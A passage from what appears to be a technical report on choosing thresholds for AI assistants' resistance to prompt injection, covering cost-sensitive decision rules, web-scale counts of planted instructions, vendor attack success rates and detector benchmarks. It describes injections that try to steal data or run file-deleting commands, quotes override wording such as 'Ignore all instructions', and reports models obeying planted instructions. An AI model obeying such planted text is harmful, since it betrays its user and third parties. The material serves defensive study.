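If half the training cases are attacks and both errors are penalised equally, β is 1. At a real base rate of eight attacks per million cases, this is the right threshold only if a miss is 125,000 times as bad as a false alarm. A developer who thinks a miss is 1,000 times as bad could instead train on 125 legitimate cases for every attack or, equivalently in theory, keep the even mix and penalise false alarms 125 times as heavily. Elkan's general formula for the first method multiplies the number of legitimate examples by q*/(1 − q*), which moves the learner's decision threshold from a probability of one half to q*.

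Each penalty is the difference in reward between resisting and acting in one kind of case, so the penalties depend on all four outcomes. Elkan shows how easily people get this wrong with a widely used set of costs for bank loans, in which refusing a bad borrower costs nothing and refusing a good one costs 1. Refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same cash whoever applied, so the two entries should be equal. It is easy to make the same mistake in hijack tests. An assistant that refuses to open Bob's email leaves the user without a summary whether or not the email contains an attack. If a lost summary lowers the reward by 1 and a minor hijack lowers it by 3, the threshold is a 25% probability of attack when refusing an attack is scored as no loss, and 33% when the lost summary is counted.

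Elkan doubted the value of changing the mix of examples because it had little effect on the Bayesian and decision-tree learners of the time. Elkan recommended training on the data as given, then using the estimated probabilities to calculate the decision. An agent doesn't normally output these probabilities, but its developer could ask for them, or state in the prompt how bad each kind of error is and let the model decide.

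*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six small models' decisions followed from their own probability estimates and the stated costs. One case concerned a student at risk of dropping out, with costs given for providing unnecessary support and for failing to step in. When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just given. Mentioning the costs also changed the probabilities, although the evidence was the same. Prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning reduced the contradictions to 5–8% in three of the models, and fine-tuning brought those three below 2% on familiar wordings. The tests did not involve hijacking, and larger models may do better. Still, a developer who writes in a system message that a hijack is 1,000 times worse than a refusal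 should measure whether the threshold moves as intended.

### Correcting for a different base rate

Developers often train on far more attacks than a model will meet, since a realistic mix would contain almost none to learn from. Elkan also shows how to correct the resulting probabilities. If attacks make up a share b of the training cases and b′ of the cases in use, then

odds in use = odds from training × [b′/(1 − b′)] / [b/(1 − b)]

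For a model trained on half attacks and deployed where one case in 10,000 is an attack, this means dividing the odds by 9,999. A training probability of 99%, or odds of 99 to 1, becomes about 1% in deployment. The arithmetic is the same as in Axelsson's medical example, where a positive result from the 99% accurate test also multiplies the odds by 99.

If a miss is as harmful as 1,000 false alarms, the assistant should resist when the true probability of an attack exceeds 1 in 1,001, which corresponds to a training probability of about 91%. A model with a d′ of 3.2 that keeps the 50% threshold it learned resists 94.5% of attacks and 5.5% of legitimate cases. The total harm from its errors equals that of about 600 false alarms per 10,000 cases. With a 91% threshold, the same model is no better at recognizing attacks, but it resists 81% of attacks and 1% of legitimate cases, and the total harm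 falls by more than half, to about 290 false alarms.

The formula assumes that only the proportions of attacks and legitimate cases change, and that each kind looks the same in use as it did in training. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, show what can happen when that assumption fails. They studied filters that screen the documents a language model looks up, some of which attackers have planted to steer its answers. One filter they built missed none of the planted medical documents. After they padded those documents to a normal length with shuffled words, the filter missed 98.6% of them at its existing threshold. It still ranked most planted documents above clean ones, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.953, and at a threshold giving 5% false alarms it would have missed 32%. Correcting for the base rate would not have fixed this, because the padding had changed the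 documents' scores.

### Errors accumulate over documents and attempts

An agent may read hundreds of documents to complete one task. If it reads 200 and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of legitimate documents, the chance of finishing without a false alarm is 0.999²⁰⁰, or 82%, so about 18% of tasks have at least one. To reduce that to 1% of tasks, the false alarm rate per document would have to be about 1 in 20,000.

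Some published defences are far from this. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that its full set of defences needlessly filtered or scrutinised 5.7% of harmless retrieved texts, often technical documentation that described commands. At that rate, about half of tasks with 12 retrievals would trigger at least one false alarm, though extra scrutiny alone doesn't necessarily spoil the task.

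Misses accumulate for attackers in the same way. If each attempt succeeds with probability m, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − m)ᵏ

A model that resists 95% of attacks has a 40% chance of being hijacked at least once in ten attempts and a 92% chance in fifty.

Real cases are rarely independent. The same README may cause a false alarm every time an agent opens it, so the false alarms affect fewer tasks but make those tasks fail repeatedly. An attacker who sends the same text fifty times may gain little after the first failure, but one who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts.

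The base rate and the costs also have to refer to the same unit. Eight attacks per million documents is about one attack per 625 tasks if each task involves 200 documents. A developer who combines the rate per document with the cost of a false alarm per task will get the wrong threshold.

### Three ways to choose

To minimise expected cost, developers need estimates of the base rate and both costs. Developers who lack these can instead set a maximum acceptable false-alarm rate and choose the threshold that catches the most attacks without exceeding it. Jacob and colleagues compare detectors at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) also compares detectors at low false-alarm rates, because blocking legitimate prompts interrupts people's work and erodes their trust in the safeguard.

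A third method, minimax, picks the threshold whose worst result over all possible base rates is least bad. For any threshold, the expected cost is a weighted average of the cost when everything is an attack and the cost when nothing is. The worst case is the larger of the two, and it is smallest when they are equal:

miss rate × cost of a miss = false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm

The table shows the results of these methods for a model with a d′ of 3.2, again counting each miss as 1,000 false alarms. The last two columns give the total loss per million cases, measured in false alarms.

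| Method | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Cost with 8 attacks per million | Cost with 1,000 attacks per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never resist | 0% | 0% | 8,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Least expected cost, assuming 8 attacks per million | 54% | 0.09% | 4,650 | 465,000 |
| False-alarm budget of 0.1% | 54% | 0.1% | 4,650 | 457,000 |
| Minimax over base rates up to 1 in 1,000 | 94.5% | 5.5% | 55,000 | 110,000 |
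| Minimax over all base rates | 99.9% | 53% | 530,000 | 530,000 |

Full minimax makes the assistant resist more than half of all legitimate instructions because it guards against the possibility that every instruction is an attack. Limiting the range to base rates that might really occur is more sensible, but if attacks stay at eight per million, the resulting threshold still has twelve times the expected loss of the best threshold and several times that of never resisting.

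The 0.1% budget does as well as the optimum here only because it happens to be close to the best false-alarm rate. At a given base rate, every budget implies how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. For this model, if eight cases in a million are attacks, a budget of 0.1% is ideal when a miss is about 1,060 times as bad as a false alarm. If one case in 1,000 is an attack, it is ideal only when a miss is about eight times as bad. A budget is a reasonable start when nobody knows the base rate, but the developer should revisit it if attacks become more common.

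Many developers publish too little for anyone to make this choice. Kumar and Sahaym found that none of the defences they surveyed had a threshold based on the harm at stake, and 12 of the 21 evaluations they examined gave no false-alarm rate for the setting in use.

### Who bears the costs

Ulvila and Gaffney count the time spent responding to a false alarm and the slower service that everyone else gets meanwhile. For a missed intrusion, they count the damage and the work of repairing it. The two errors often harm different people. If the email assistant forwards the inbox, Bob gets messages written by the user's colleagues and clients, who had no say in how cautious the assistant should be. If it ignores a genuine request to confirm a meeting, the harm falls mostly on the user and the sender.

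The developer bears only part of the harm from wrongly refusing or wrongly complying. A publicised hijack may harm a company far more than thousands of small refusals that nobody reports, which would favour too much caution. A company that competes on convenience and bears no losses from leaked data has the opposite incentive. The threshold that suits the developer may therefore be stricter or looser than the one that minimises total harm.

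Jacob and colleagues describe a similar conflict over where to run a detector. An application's developer can screen only that application's traffic, which includes outside text. A model provider that screens all its traffic also covers ordinary chat, where users are unlikely to attack themselves. Those users would get false alarms and almost no protection, so a provider's detector needs a particularly low false-alarm rate.

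### Different thresholds for different actions

Costs also vary between actions within one application. In Elkan's credit card example, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs $20 in annoyance. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. To minimize expected cost, the bank should refuse a $10 payment if the probability of fraud is above 40%, a $100 payment if it is above 15% and a $10,000 payment if it is above about 2%. The threshold never falls below 1.96%, because the profit from a legitimate payment also grows with its size.

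An assistant should resist on weaker evidence when an instruction would send money than when it would only affect a summary. A diverted payment may be impossible to recover, while the user can often spot and ignore a strange sentence in a summary. The base rate of attacks may also be higher among dangerous requests. Few honest correspondents ask an assistant to forward an entire inbox, so a large share of such requests may be attacks even if attacks are rare overall. False alarms can also do harm, for example when the assistant fails to pay a large genuine invoice on time. The decision therefore depends on the ratio of the harm from a missed attack to the harm from a false alarm, not just on the sum at risk.

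Hermon and colleagues contrast financial agents with translators. A product review might include an order to disregard the other reviews and call the product terrible. A translator should translate that sentence like any other, so its probability threshold should be close to 1, while the threshold for an agent that moves money should be close to 0. They argue that no fixed policy suits every deployment and that developers should make resistance adjustable. A more capable model would face fewer ambiguous cases, but its developer would still have to specify how harmful each kind of error would be in the remaining ones.

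The model in the earlier example used one threshold for email and another for code, which lowered its combined d′. The different thresholds may still be right, because the harm from wrongly refusing or wrongly complying can differ between email and code. Training that evened out the thresholds could raise the combined d′ while making the model worse to use.

### When asking is cheaper

An assistant that can ask the user has a third option. If the user always answers correctly, asking costs only the user's time. It is the best choice when that cost is lower than both the expected cost of acting and the expected cost of resisting:

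cost of asking / cost of a miss < q < 1 − (cost of asking / cost of a false alarm)

Suppose a false alarm is ten times as bad as asking a question, and a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. The assistant should act without asking if the probability of an attack is below 0.01%. Between 0.01% and 90% it should ask, and above 90% it should resist without asking. If asking is as bad as a false alarm, the assistant should never ask.

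With eight attacks per million and a d′ of 3.2, this policy stops 79% of attacks instead of 54% and lowers the total cost from about 4,650 to 2,500. But the assistant asks about 8,400 or so legitimate instructions to stop six attacks, which is more than 1,300 needless questions for each useful one. Axelsson's operators would have stopped reading alarms at a much lower ratio of false to real ones. If users approve more than about a third of the attacks they are asked about, the policy has a higher total cost than never asking. Asking therefore works best for a few consequential actions, where the user has a reason to read the question.

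Many defences still depend on people. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that 10 of the 41 it surveyed require someone to step in, and it questions how far users would accept this. *ConfGuard* (2026) is a monitor for agents that schedule machine maintenance. With no attacks, its full system costs $6.90 per decision, of which $3.60 pays for referring cases to a person, so an operator who expects few attacks is paying mainly for the referrals. Under one combined attack, the system costs $55 per decision, compared with $1,065 for an undefended agent.

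*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting before responding to an alarm, another middle course between acting on every alarm and ignoring them all. An assistant could similarly continue with the harmless parts of a task and postpone a payment until it has checked the request.

### When attackers respond to the threshold

Attackers choose whether to attack, so the base rate, treated as fixed so far, can change with the threshold. An attempt is worthwhile when its chance of success multiplied by the gain exceeds its cost, so a high miss rate attracts more attempts. The best threshold for eight attacks per million may let enough of them succeed to attract more. If attacks rise to 80 per million, β falls from 125 to 12.5. For a model with a d′ of 3.2, moving to the new best threshold raises the hit rate from 54% to 79% and the false alarm rate from 0.09% to 0.84%.

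If resisting attacks also discourages future ones, a developer should train the model to resist somewhat more often than the basic rule recommends. But planting text on a web page costs very little, and the same text can reach many assistants, so attacks may remain profitable even against a model that resists 95% of them. One developer's caution also has little effect on attackers targeting every assistant at once, and much of the benefit of any deterrence goes to other companies' users. Deterrence is most likely to work when each attempt takes real effort, as with an attack tailored to one firm's payment process.

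A defence that works can also lead developers to weaken it. If attackers give up, nearly every remaining alarm is false, and a developer who looks only at recent data will want to raise the threshold, which makes attacks worthwhile again. A low number of attacks is therefore a weak reason to relax a defence, because the defence may be keeping the number low.

Attackers can also exploit a system's tendency to refuse too much. Kumar and Sahaym assume an attacker who knows the thresholds and may want a filter to block honest documents or distrust the people who supply them. An attack on *ConfGuard* forced the system to keep referring decisions to a person, which cost $43 per decision in labour and yielded no useful maintenance, even though the attacker had hijacked nothing.

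## Field evidence: how often attacks occur and what developers report

The base rate of eight attacks per million in the earlier examples comes from a count of web pages. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for instructions planted for AI systems to read. They processed about half of the October 2025 edition, or 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites).

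The researchers searched for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, mostly orders to disregard earlier instructions, and found 27,860 matches. After grouping similar matches and checking them, partly by hand, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts. That is about 8 pages per million, out of 1.2 billion pages.

The team did not confirm the other 57% of the matches. Such phrases also appear in tutorials, documentation, code samples and news articles about prompt injection. The team confirmed no injection on 10,674 of the flagged pages, so the search's false-alarm rate was only about 9 pages per million. But real injections are just as rare, so a flagged page was still slightly more likely to be harmless than not. Axelsson's argument about intrusion detectors applies here almost exactly. Nobody knows how many injections the search missed, so its hit rate and d′ can't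 be measured.

### What eight per million does and doesn't measure

The figure is a lower bound on how many web pages contain planted instructions. A phrase search misses injections that are in other languages, in images, or in disguised or indirect wording. Common Crawl also has few pages that require a login. And a site can show its instructions only to AI agents while giving an ordinary crawler a clean page.

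An agent may still meet fewer than eight injections per million pages, because about 45% of the confirmed injections were in HTTP headers, the technical information sent with a page. An agent that reads only the page's text never receives them. The archive also counts each page once, however many agents visit it. Weighting pages by visits might lower the figure, since Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates on the 10,000 most popular sites than on obscure ones. But even among popular sites, job boards and shopping sites had higher rates, and people might well send agents to these.

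The injections are also heavily clustered. The 285 affected hosts average 34 affected pages each, often because the operator added the same text throughout the site. A single average describes agents' exposure poorly, because most agents will never visit one of these hosts, while an agent that applies for jobs on an affected board may come across injections every day.

Site operators wrote 81% of the injections. Other people wrote the rest, in job postings, marketplace listings and comments. These third-party injections are the closest to the case of Bob's email, and they appeared on 2,185 pages, or 1.8 per million.

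### What the instructions ask for

To study the purposes of injections, the team added 3,312 more from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. The team found these by searching for the phrases directly, so they can't be used to estimate how often injections occur. The table covers all 15,387 injections. Its rows add up to more than that because some injections have several purposes.

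| Purpose | Injections | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems, mostly by making them output nonsense | 8,894 | 7,311 |
| Protecting personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 3,358 |
| Exposing automated visitors | 3,096 | 2,356 |
| Overriding the task for no clear reason | 2,632 | 1,460 |
| Promoting a product, a page or a job candidate | 1,521 | 1,257 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

Many of these are defences, protests or jokes. Examples include a request to print the same word five million times, bans on companies training models on the page, and requests that any AI filling in a form reveal itself with a set phrase. But the disruptive group includes 157 orders to run commands, some of which would delete files or databases.

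All of these count as hijacking attempts in the sense used here, because a website's operator has no authority over what a visitor's assistant does. They differ greatly in how much harm they do when they succeed. An assistant that returns random numbers instead of a summary wastes a minute of its user's time. One that respects a copyright notice may be doing what its user would have wanted anyway.

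A developer worried about leaked data should therefore combine the cost of a leak with the base rate of attempted data theft, not the overall rate of eight per million. Even if all ten pages with attempts at data theft came from Common Crawl, their rate would be about 0.008 per million, roughly a thousandth of the overall rate. Under the rule for least expected cost, the best β would then be about 1,000 times as high for the same costs. The true gap between the two rates is probably smaller, because someone who seriously wants to steal data has more reason than a prankster to avoid well-known phrases, and the search would miss anyone who did.

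### Google's scan

Google described a similar search of Common Crawl in a 2026 post on its security blog. Its researchers first searched for common injection phrases. They then had Gemini, Google's language model, judge the intent of each suspicious passage and whether it was out of place in its document, and checked the results by hand. As in the other study, most of the phrase matches were harmless, including research papers and security articles.

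The researchers sorted most of the real injections into six groups: pranks, helpful guidance for AI summaries, promotion in search results, attempts to keep AI agents away, data theft, and destruction. SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* describes a prank that tells assistants to tweet like a baby bird and an instruction to collect credentials and email them to the attacker. Google found little sign of the more advanced methods that security researchers had already published, and thought many of the destructive and data-stealing attempts were experiments or pranks by individual website owners.

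The base rate of attacks depends partly on what counts as an attack. For example, one site's hidden text asked AI systems to add relevant context to their summaries, which Google considered benign. An assistant that followed this text might serve its user well, but a tester who labels every hidden instruction an attack would count that as a failure.

Google repeated the scan on several editions of the archive and found that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. If that pace continued, they would triple in a year. But Google published no counts, so the rise could represent a handful of pages or thousands. Monthly editions of Common Crawl also vary between two and three billion pages, and Google did not say in its post whether it adjusted for this.

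Khodayari and colleagues studied how long injections persist. They retrieved older copies of the affected pages from the Internet Archive, and 66% of the copies from a year earlier already contained an injection. This suggests that many of the injections an agent encounters on the web are old, static text. These data can't show whether the total number of injections is growing, because the sample did not include pages whose owners had removed their injections before October 2025.

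### Email, code repositories and tool outputs

Researchers can count injections on public web pages because anyone can download an archive of the pages. The two scans provide no base rate for private email, private code repositories or the outputs of a company's internal tools, and Google left social media for a separate study. Experiments such as *You Told Me to Do It* can't provide these rates either, because the experimenter decides how many attacks to include.

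Known vulnerabilities show which attacks are possible, but not how often they occur. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed planted text to extract data without any action by the user. A mailbox may well attract more serious attacks than a web page because the attacker can choose the victim, sending a message costs almost nothing, and the assistant that reads it often has access to private information. But spam filters may remove some attacks before the assistant sees them. Applying the web figure to an email assistant is therefore a guess that could be too high or too low.

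A company could estimate the rate in its own mail by having people read a random sample, but the sample would have to be very large. If reviewers find no attacks in n messages, they can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. To show that it is below eight per million, they would need to read about 375,000 messages. Screening with a detector first would save most of that work, but the estimate would leave out every attack the detector misses.

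### Whether models obey the injections already on the web

Khodayari and colleagues drew 100 distinct injections at random and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received each page in four forms: plain text, HTML code, the raw server response including headers, and a structured snapshot of the page as a browser displays it. The team inspected all 5,200 resulting runs.

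The models followed the planted instruction in 81 runs, or 1.6%. Small models, with up to 8 billion parameters, did so in 4.2% of runs, and large open models in 1.2%. The rate was 0.6% for medium-sized models and also for the two closed models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini.

The remaining 98.4% includes 654 runs in which the model failed to produce a usable answer, mainly because the page was too long for it, so the figure slightly overstates how often the models resisted the attack. Excluding those runs, the models complied 1.8% of the time. They explicitly pointed out the injection in only 16% of all runs, and in six cases a model identified the malicious instruction and obeyed it anyway.

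Compliance varied widely with the form of the page. It was 3.9% with plain text, 1.1% with HTML and with snapshots, and 0.2% with raw responses. Leaving out failed runs raises the HTML figure only to about 1.4%, so they explain little of the gap between HTML and plain text. Khodayari and colleagues attribute the gap to hidden text. About 87% of the injections in their collection were invisible to human visitors, for example because the letters were tiny or the same colour as the background. Converting a page to plain text removes the signs of hiding that HTML preserves, so the injection looks like any other sentence.

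Converting a page to plain text removes evidence, so signal detection theory predicts that it should reduce sensitivity and not just move the threshold. This experiment can't confirm that, because it included no pages with instructions that the models should have followed.

Together, the two results suggest that an agent summarising random web pages would obey a planted instruction about once in every 8 million pages. This estimate is rough because the sample gave every distinct injection equal weight, although 54 templates account for 95% of the injections in the collection. A summariser also has less opportunity to do damage than an agent that can send messages or spend money.

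### What developers publish about their models

Developers test their models against much stronger attacks than these. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company trained through self-play, partly because its latest models had become too good for the usual tests to tell them apart. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company retires two older injection tests for the same reason. (A system card is the document in which a developer describes a model's safety tests.)

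The table gives attack success rates for models from Anthropic and OpenAI. VentureBeat and Digital Applied (2026) took the Claude figures from Anthropic's system cards. The OpenAI figures are for attacks hidden in third-party content.

| Model | Setting | Attack success rate | Attempts allowed | False-alarm rate given with it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 0% | 200 | None | VentureBeat |
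| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 1 | None | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 78.6% | 200 | None | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 57.1% | 200 | None | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding | 2.09% | 200 per scenario | None | Digital Applied |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding | 0.41% | 200 per scenario | None | Digital Applied |
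| GPT-5.6 Sol | Third-party content | 3.77% | Average per query | None | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Third-party content | 0.21% | Average per query | None | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Sol | Third-party content | 2.87% | Not stated | None | Cross |

Both companies have since released newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. In its post on its web scan, Google says its red teams (staff who attack the company's own systems) test Gemini, but it gives no success rates.

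OpenAI also tests direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the system or developer message. These now almost never succeed. GPT-6 Astra resists 99.99% of them, and Cross reports the same figure for GPT-6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) found a similar gap for GPT-5.6, which rarely failed on direct attacks but failed more often when the attack arrived through tools or outside content. The resistance rate for direct attacks is therefore weak evidence of how an email assistant will treat Bob's message.

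### How attempts and attacks change the figures

The results for Claude Opus 4.6 show how much the attack success rate depends on the number of attempts. With the graphical interface and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, eight would raise the success rate to about 79%, but in the test it took 200. Attacks evidently succeeded right away in some scenarios and failed almost every time in others, so assuming independence would have greatly overstated the danger of repeated attempts.

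The number of attempts also affects sensitivity. For the same model in the same setting, allowing 200 attempts instead of one lowers the hit rate from 82.2% to 21.4%, which reduces d′ by about 1.7 at any fixed false-alarm rate. This drop is about twice the improvement from training in the earlier worked example.

A success rate can be ambiguous even when the number of attempts is reported. Digital Applied reports a 0.41% success rate for adaptive attacks on Fable 5, with 200 attempts per scenario. This could be the share of scenarios in which any attempt worked, which would make the model very hard to hijack in that setting. It could also be the share of attempts that worked, in which case an attacker making 200 independent attempts would succeed in 56% of scenarios.

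Comparing figures from different system cards is risky too. The coding attacks succeeded 2.09% of the time against Opus 4.8 but never against the earlier Opus 4.6. The later model may have been more vulnerable, or Anthropic may have used better attacks. OpenAI warns that scores on its content-safety tests are generally not comparable between cards, because it keeps changing the tests and graders.

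Comparisons within one card are safer, but they still depend on where the attacks came from. OpenAI used its GPT-Red approach both to train GPT-6 Astra against an automated attacker and to measure the model's resistance to injection, so some of the improvement may be specific to that style of attack. Half the prompts in OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker it had kept out of training, which is better evidence that resistance carries over to unfamiliar attacks. Outside tests also help. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result up to then on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that develops automated attacks.

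### What the missing false-alarm rates would settle

None of the figures in the table allows an estimate of sensitivity, because none comes with a false-alarm rate for legitimate instructions in the same setting. Some training experiments, including OpenAI's *IH-Challenge*, report both kinds of error.

OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra can be used to estimate how much false alarms would have risen if the newer model were only more suspicious. The hit rate rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. If the distributions are normal and equally wide, and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, d′ increased by about 1.1. If only the threshold had moved, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would have risen to about 2.2%, and one of 1% to about 11%. Users would probably notice a rise to 11%, but they could easily miss a rise to 2.2%, since an assistant that quietly skips one legitimate instruction in 45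 may just seem a little careless.

Some evidence suggests that Astra has not become more cautious in general. OpenAI trained it to resist injections while still completing legitimate tasks, and found that it refuses fewer harmless requests on sensitive subjects than its predecessors and handles harmful ones more safely. But those tests only cover users' requests. A model could become more willing to help its user while ignoring more of the legitimate steps in a README. Astra is also more capable overall, so it is probably better at recognizing attacks. Its false-alarm rate on ordinary agent tasks would show how much of its improved resistance comes from better recognition rather than general caution.

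Where attacks are rare, even a small rise in false alarms could outweigh the gain. At eight attacks per million pages, the improvement from 96.23% to 99.79% stops one more attack in every 3.5 million pages. If the false-alarm rate also rose by a tenth of a percentage point, the model would wrongly resist about 3,500 more legitimate pages for each extra attack stopped. The benefit on today's web is probably even smaller, since most injections there are much cruder than GPT-Red's. The benefit could be far larger for an agent that faces targeted attacks.

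Developers report both excessive refusal and excessive compliance when they test how models respond to users' own requests for help with security work. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. By contrast, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, of the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped most often with legitimate and dual-use security tasks and refused malicious ones least often. A change in the threshold for refusing would produce either pattern, but without the rates, outsiders can't tell whether the models' ability to distinguish malicious requests from legitimate ones also changed.

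On prompt injection, the same card's summary covers only one side of the tradeoff. Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test Anthropic reports, but the company adds that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

The card also gives a rare public account of a developer choosing a threshold. Opus 5.5 runs with classifiers that screen for dangerous cybersecurity requests. Anthropic gave these classifiers a "temporarily wider safety margin" against jailbreaks while it works to reduce their false alarms.

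## Experiments with detectors whose threshold can be moved

Because a detector gives each text a score, a tester can apply every threshold to the same scores and get the whole ROC curve from one test run. A trained model's refusals don't come with a score. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, point out that refusals depend on the model's training and on how it generates text, so a tester usually gets one operating point per model. They add that a user can sometimes rephrase after a refusal, whereas a text that a detector blocks never reaches the model.

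### The low-false-alarm standard

Jacob and colleagues argued that testers should compare detectors at false-alarm rates of 1% or less, because attacks are rare. The harmless text in their benchmark, PromptShield, includes ordinary chat requests and application requests that combine a developer's prompt with outside data. They made attacks by adding an unrelated order to the outside data. Some orders stood alone, while others followed a command to ignore the earlier instruction, a fake answer to the original task, or both. The training and evaluation parts use different datasets and different linking phrases, so a detector can't do well by memorising "Ignore all instructions".

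The team trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on 20,000 examples, then tested it and existing detectors such as Meta's PromptGuard on about 24,000 others. The table gives the hit rates, the d′ they imply for PromptShield, and the share of PromptShield's alarms that would be real if eight texts in a million were attacks.

| False-alarm rate | PromptGuard hit rate | PromptShield hit rate | PromptShield d′ | Real alarms (PromptShield) |
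|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.8% | 94.8% | 3.95 | 1 in 1,300 |
| 0.5% | 12.4% | 87.8% | 3.74 | 1 in 710 |
| 0.1% | 9.4% | 65.3% | 3.48 | 1 in 190 |
| 0.05% | 1.5% | 47.5% | 3.23 | 1 in 130 |

Meta had reported that PromptGuard caught 71% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate in Meta's own tests, over five times its result here. PromptShield had an advantage because it was trained on data that its developers had collected for the same purpose as the test. They also chose the thresholds using the evaluation data, which they later said was a mistake. A developer who uses a detector has to set the threshold in advance, so the actual false-alarm rate may differ from the intended one.

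PromptShield's d′ falls from 3.95 to 3.23 as the threshold rises, although the detector stays the same. On z axes, its four points lie near a line with a slope of about 1.75, steeper than almost all the curves Swets collected. The scores of harmless texts therefore vary more than those of attacks. This is expected because the benchmark draws its harmless texts from many sources and builds most of its attacks from a few templates.

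### How many alarms would be real

If PromptShield screened a million web pages at its 0.1% setting and eight contained injections, as in the Common Crawl count, it would flag about five of the eight, along with about 1,000 harmless pages. Only about 1 in 190 flagged pages would contain an injection.

This calculation assumes that web pages cause false alarms as often as the benchmark's harmless texts, and that injections on the web are as easy to catch as those in the benchmark. Either assumption could be badly wrong. The calculation also treats each page as one case, though a long page may need several passes through the detector.

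A stricter threshold doesn't help much. Halving the false-alarm rate to 0.05% raises the share of alarms that are real to only 1 in 130, because the hit rate falls too. About one page in 650 would have to contain an attack for half the alarms at the 0.1% setting to be real. In a similar calculation for one of their own detectors, Shire and Kim found that 89% of alarms are real when one text in ten is an attack, but only 7% are real when one in 1,000 is.

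Using PromptShield at the 0.1% setting still gives a lower expected loss than using no detector if a missed attack is worse than about 190 false alarms.

False alarms do less harm if the detector blocks nothing and instead sends whatever it flags to a slower second check. Each false alarm triggers one extra check, typically by another language model, and the user loses access to the page only if that check is also wrong. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) studies detectors for this role.

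### Why the area under the curve can mislead

OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* documents a tool that uses a language model to check whether an agent's actions and the data it receives fit the user's request. For example, it should stop an agent that tries to wire money when the user only asked about the weather. The model gives a confidence score, and the developer sets the threshold. OpenAI tested six models on 1,000 synthetic conversations, half of them containing something the tool should flag.

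The smallest model of the older generation, GPT-4.1 nano, had an area under the curve of 0.943 but caught nothing at a 1% false alarm rate. If its scores had followed two normal distributions of equal width with the same area under the curve, it would have caught about 46%. The next model up, GPT-4.1 mini, had an area of 0.993 and caught 98.6% at the same false alarm rate.

OpenAI's other figures help explain the zero. At a threshold where GPT-4.1 nano catches 80% of the bad cases, 98.2% of its alarms are real. With 500 cases of each kind, that means seven or eight false alarms, or about 1.5%. So the hit rate jumps from zero to 80% between 1% and 1.5% false alarms, probably because the model's confidence scores take only a few round values and moving the threshold adds or removes a large group of cases at once. The model would be quite useful to a developer who could tolerate 1.5% false alarms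 but useless to one with a strict limit of 1%. Raising the hit rate to 90% would raise false alarms to about 16%, which few developers would accept.

The area under the curve can also rank detectors in the wrong order for a particular false-alarm rate. On the PromptShield benchmark, PromptGuard's area was 0.874 and InjecGuard's was 0.765, but at 1% false alarms InjecGuard caught 20.4% of attacks and PromptGuard caught 12.8%. At 0.1% false alarms, PromptGuard caught more, 9.4% compared with 6.6%. The two curves cross more than once, so neither detector is better at every false-alarm rate.

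### What later detectors achieve

Comparing detectors at a fixed false-alarm rate has since become common. *PVDetector* (2026), for instance, sets its own threshold and those of rival detectors so that each flags at most 1% of harmless queries. It sets these thresholds on a sample of only 100 queries, so a threshold that flags one of them could easily flag nearly 5% of the next 10,000.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen detectors on the kind of text that agents receive. Liu replayed the correct tool calls from two simulated agent environments, AgentDojo and τ-bench, to get outputs known to be harmless, then planted attacks and replayed the calls again. A third test set, BIPIA, hides attacks in emails, tables and answers to coding questions. The table shows hit rates at 1% false alarms for five of the detectors. The last column gives the share of harmless AgentDojo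 tasks in which the detector raised at least one false alarm at its default threshold.

| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA | Tasks with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% | 3.1% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 17.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 2.1% |
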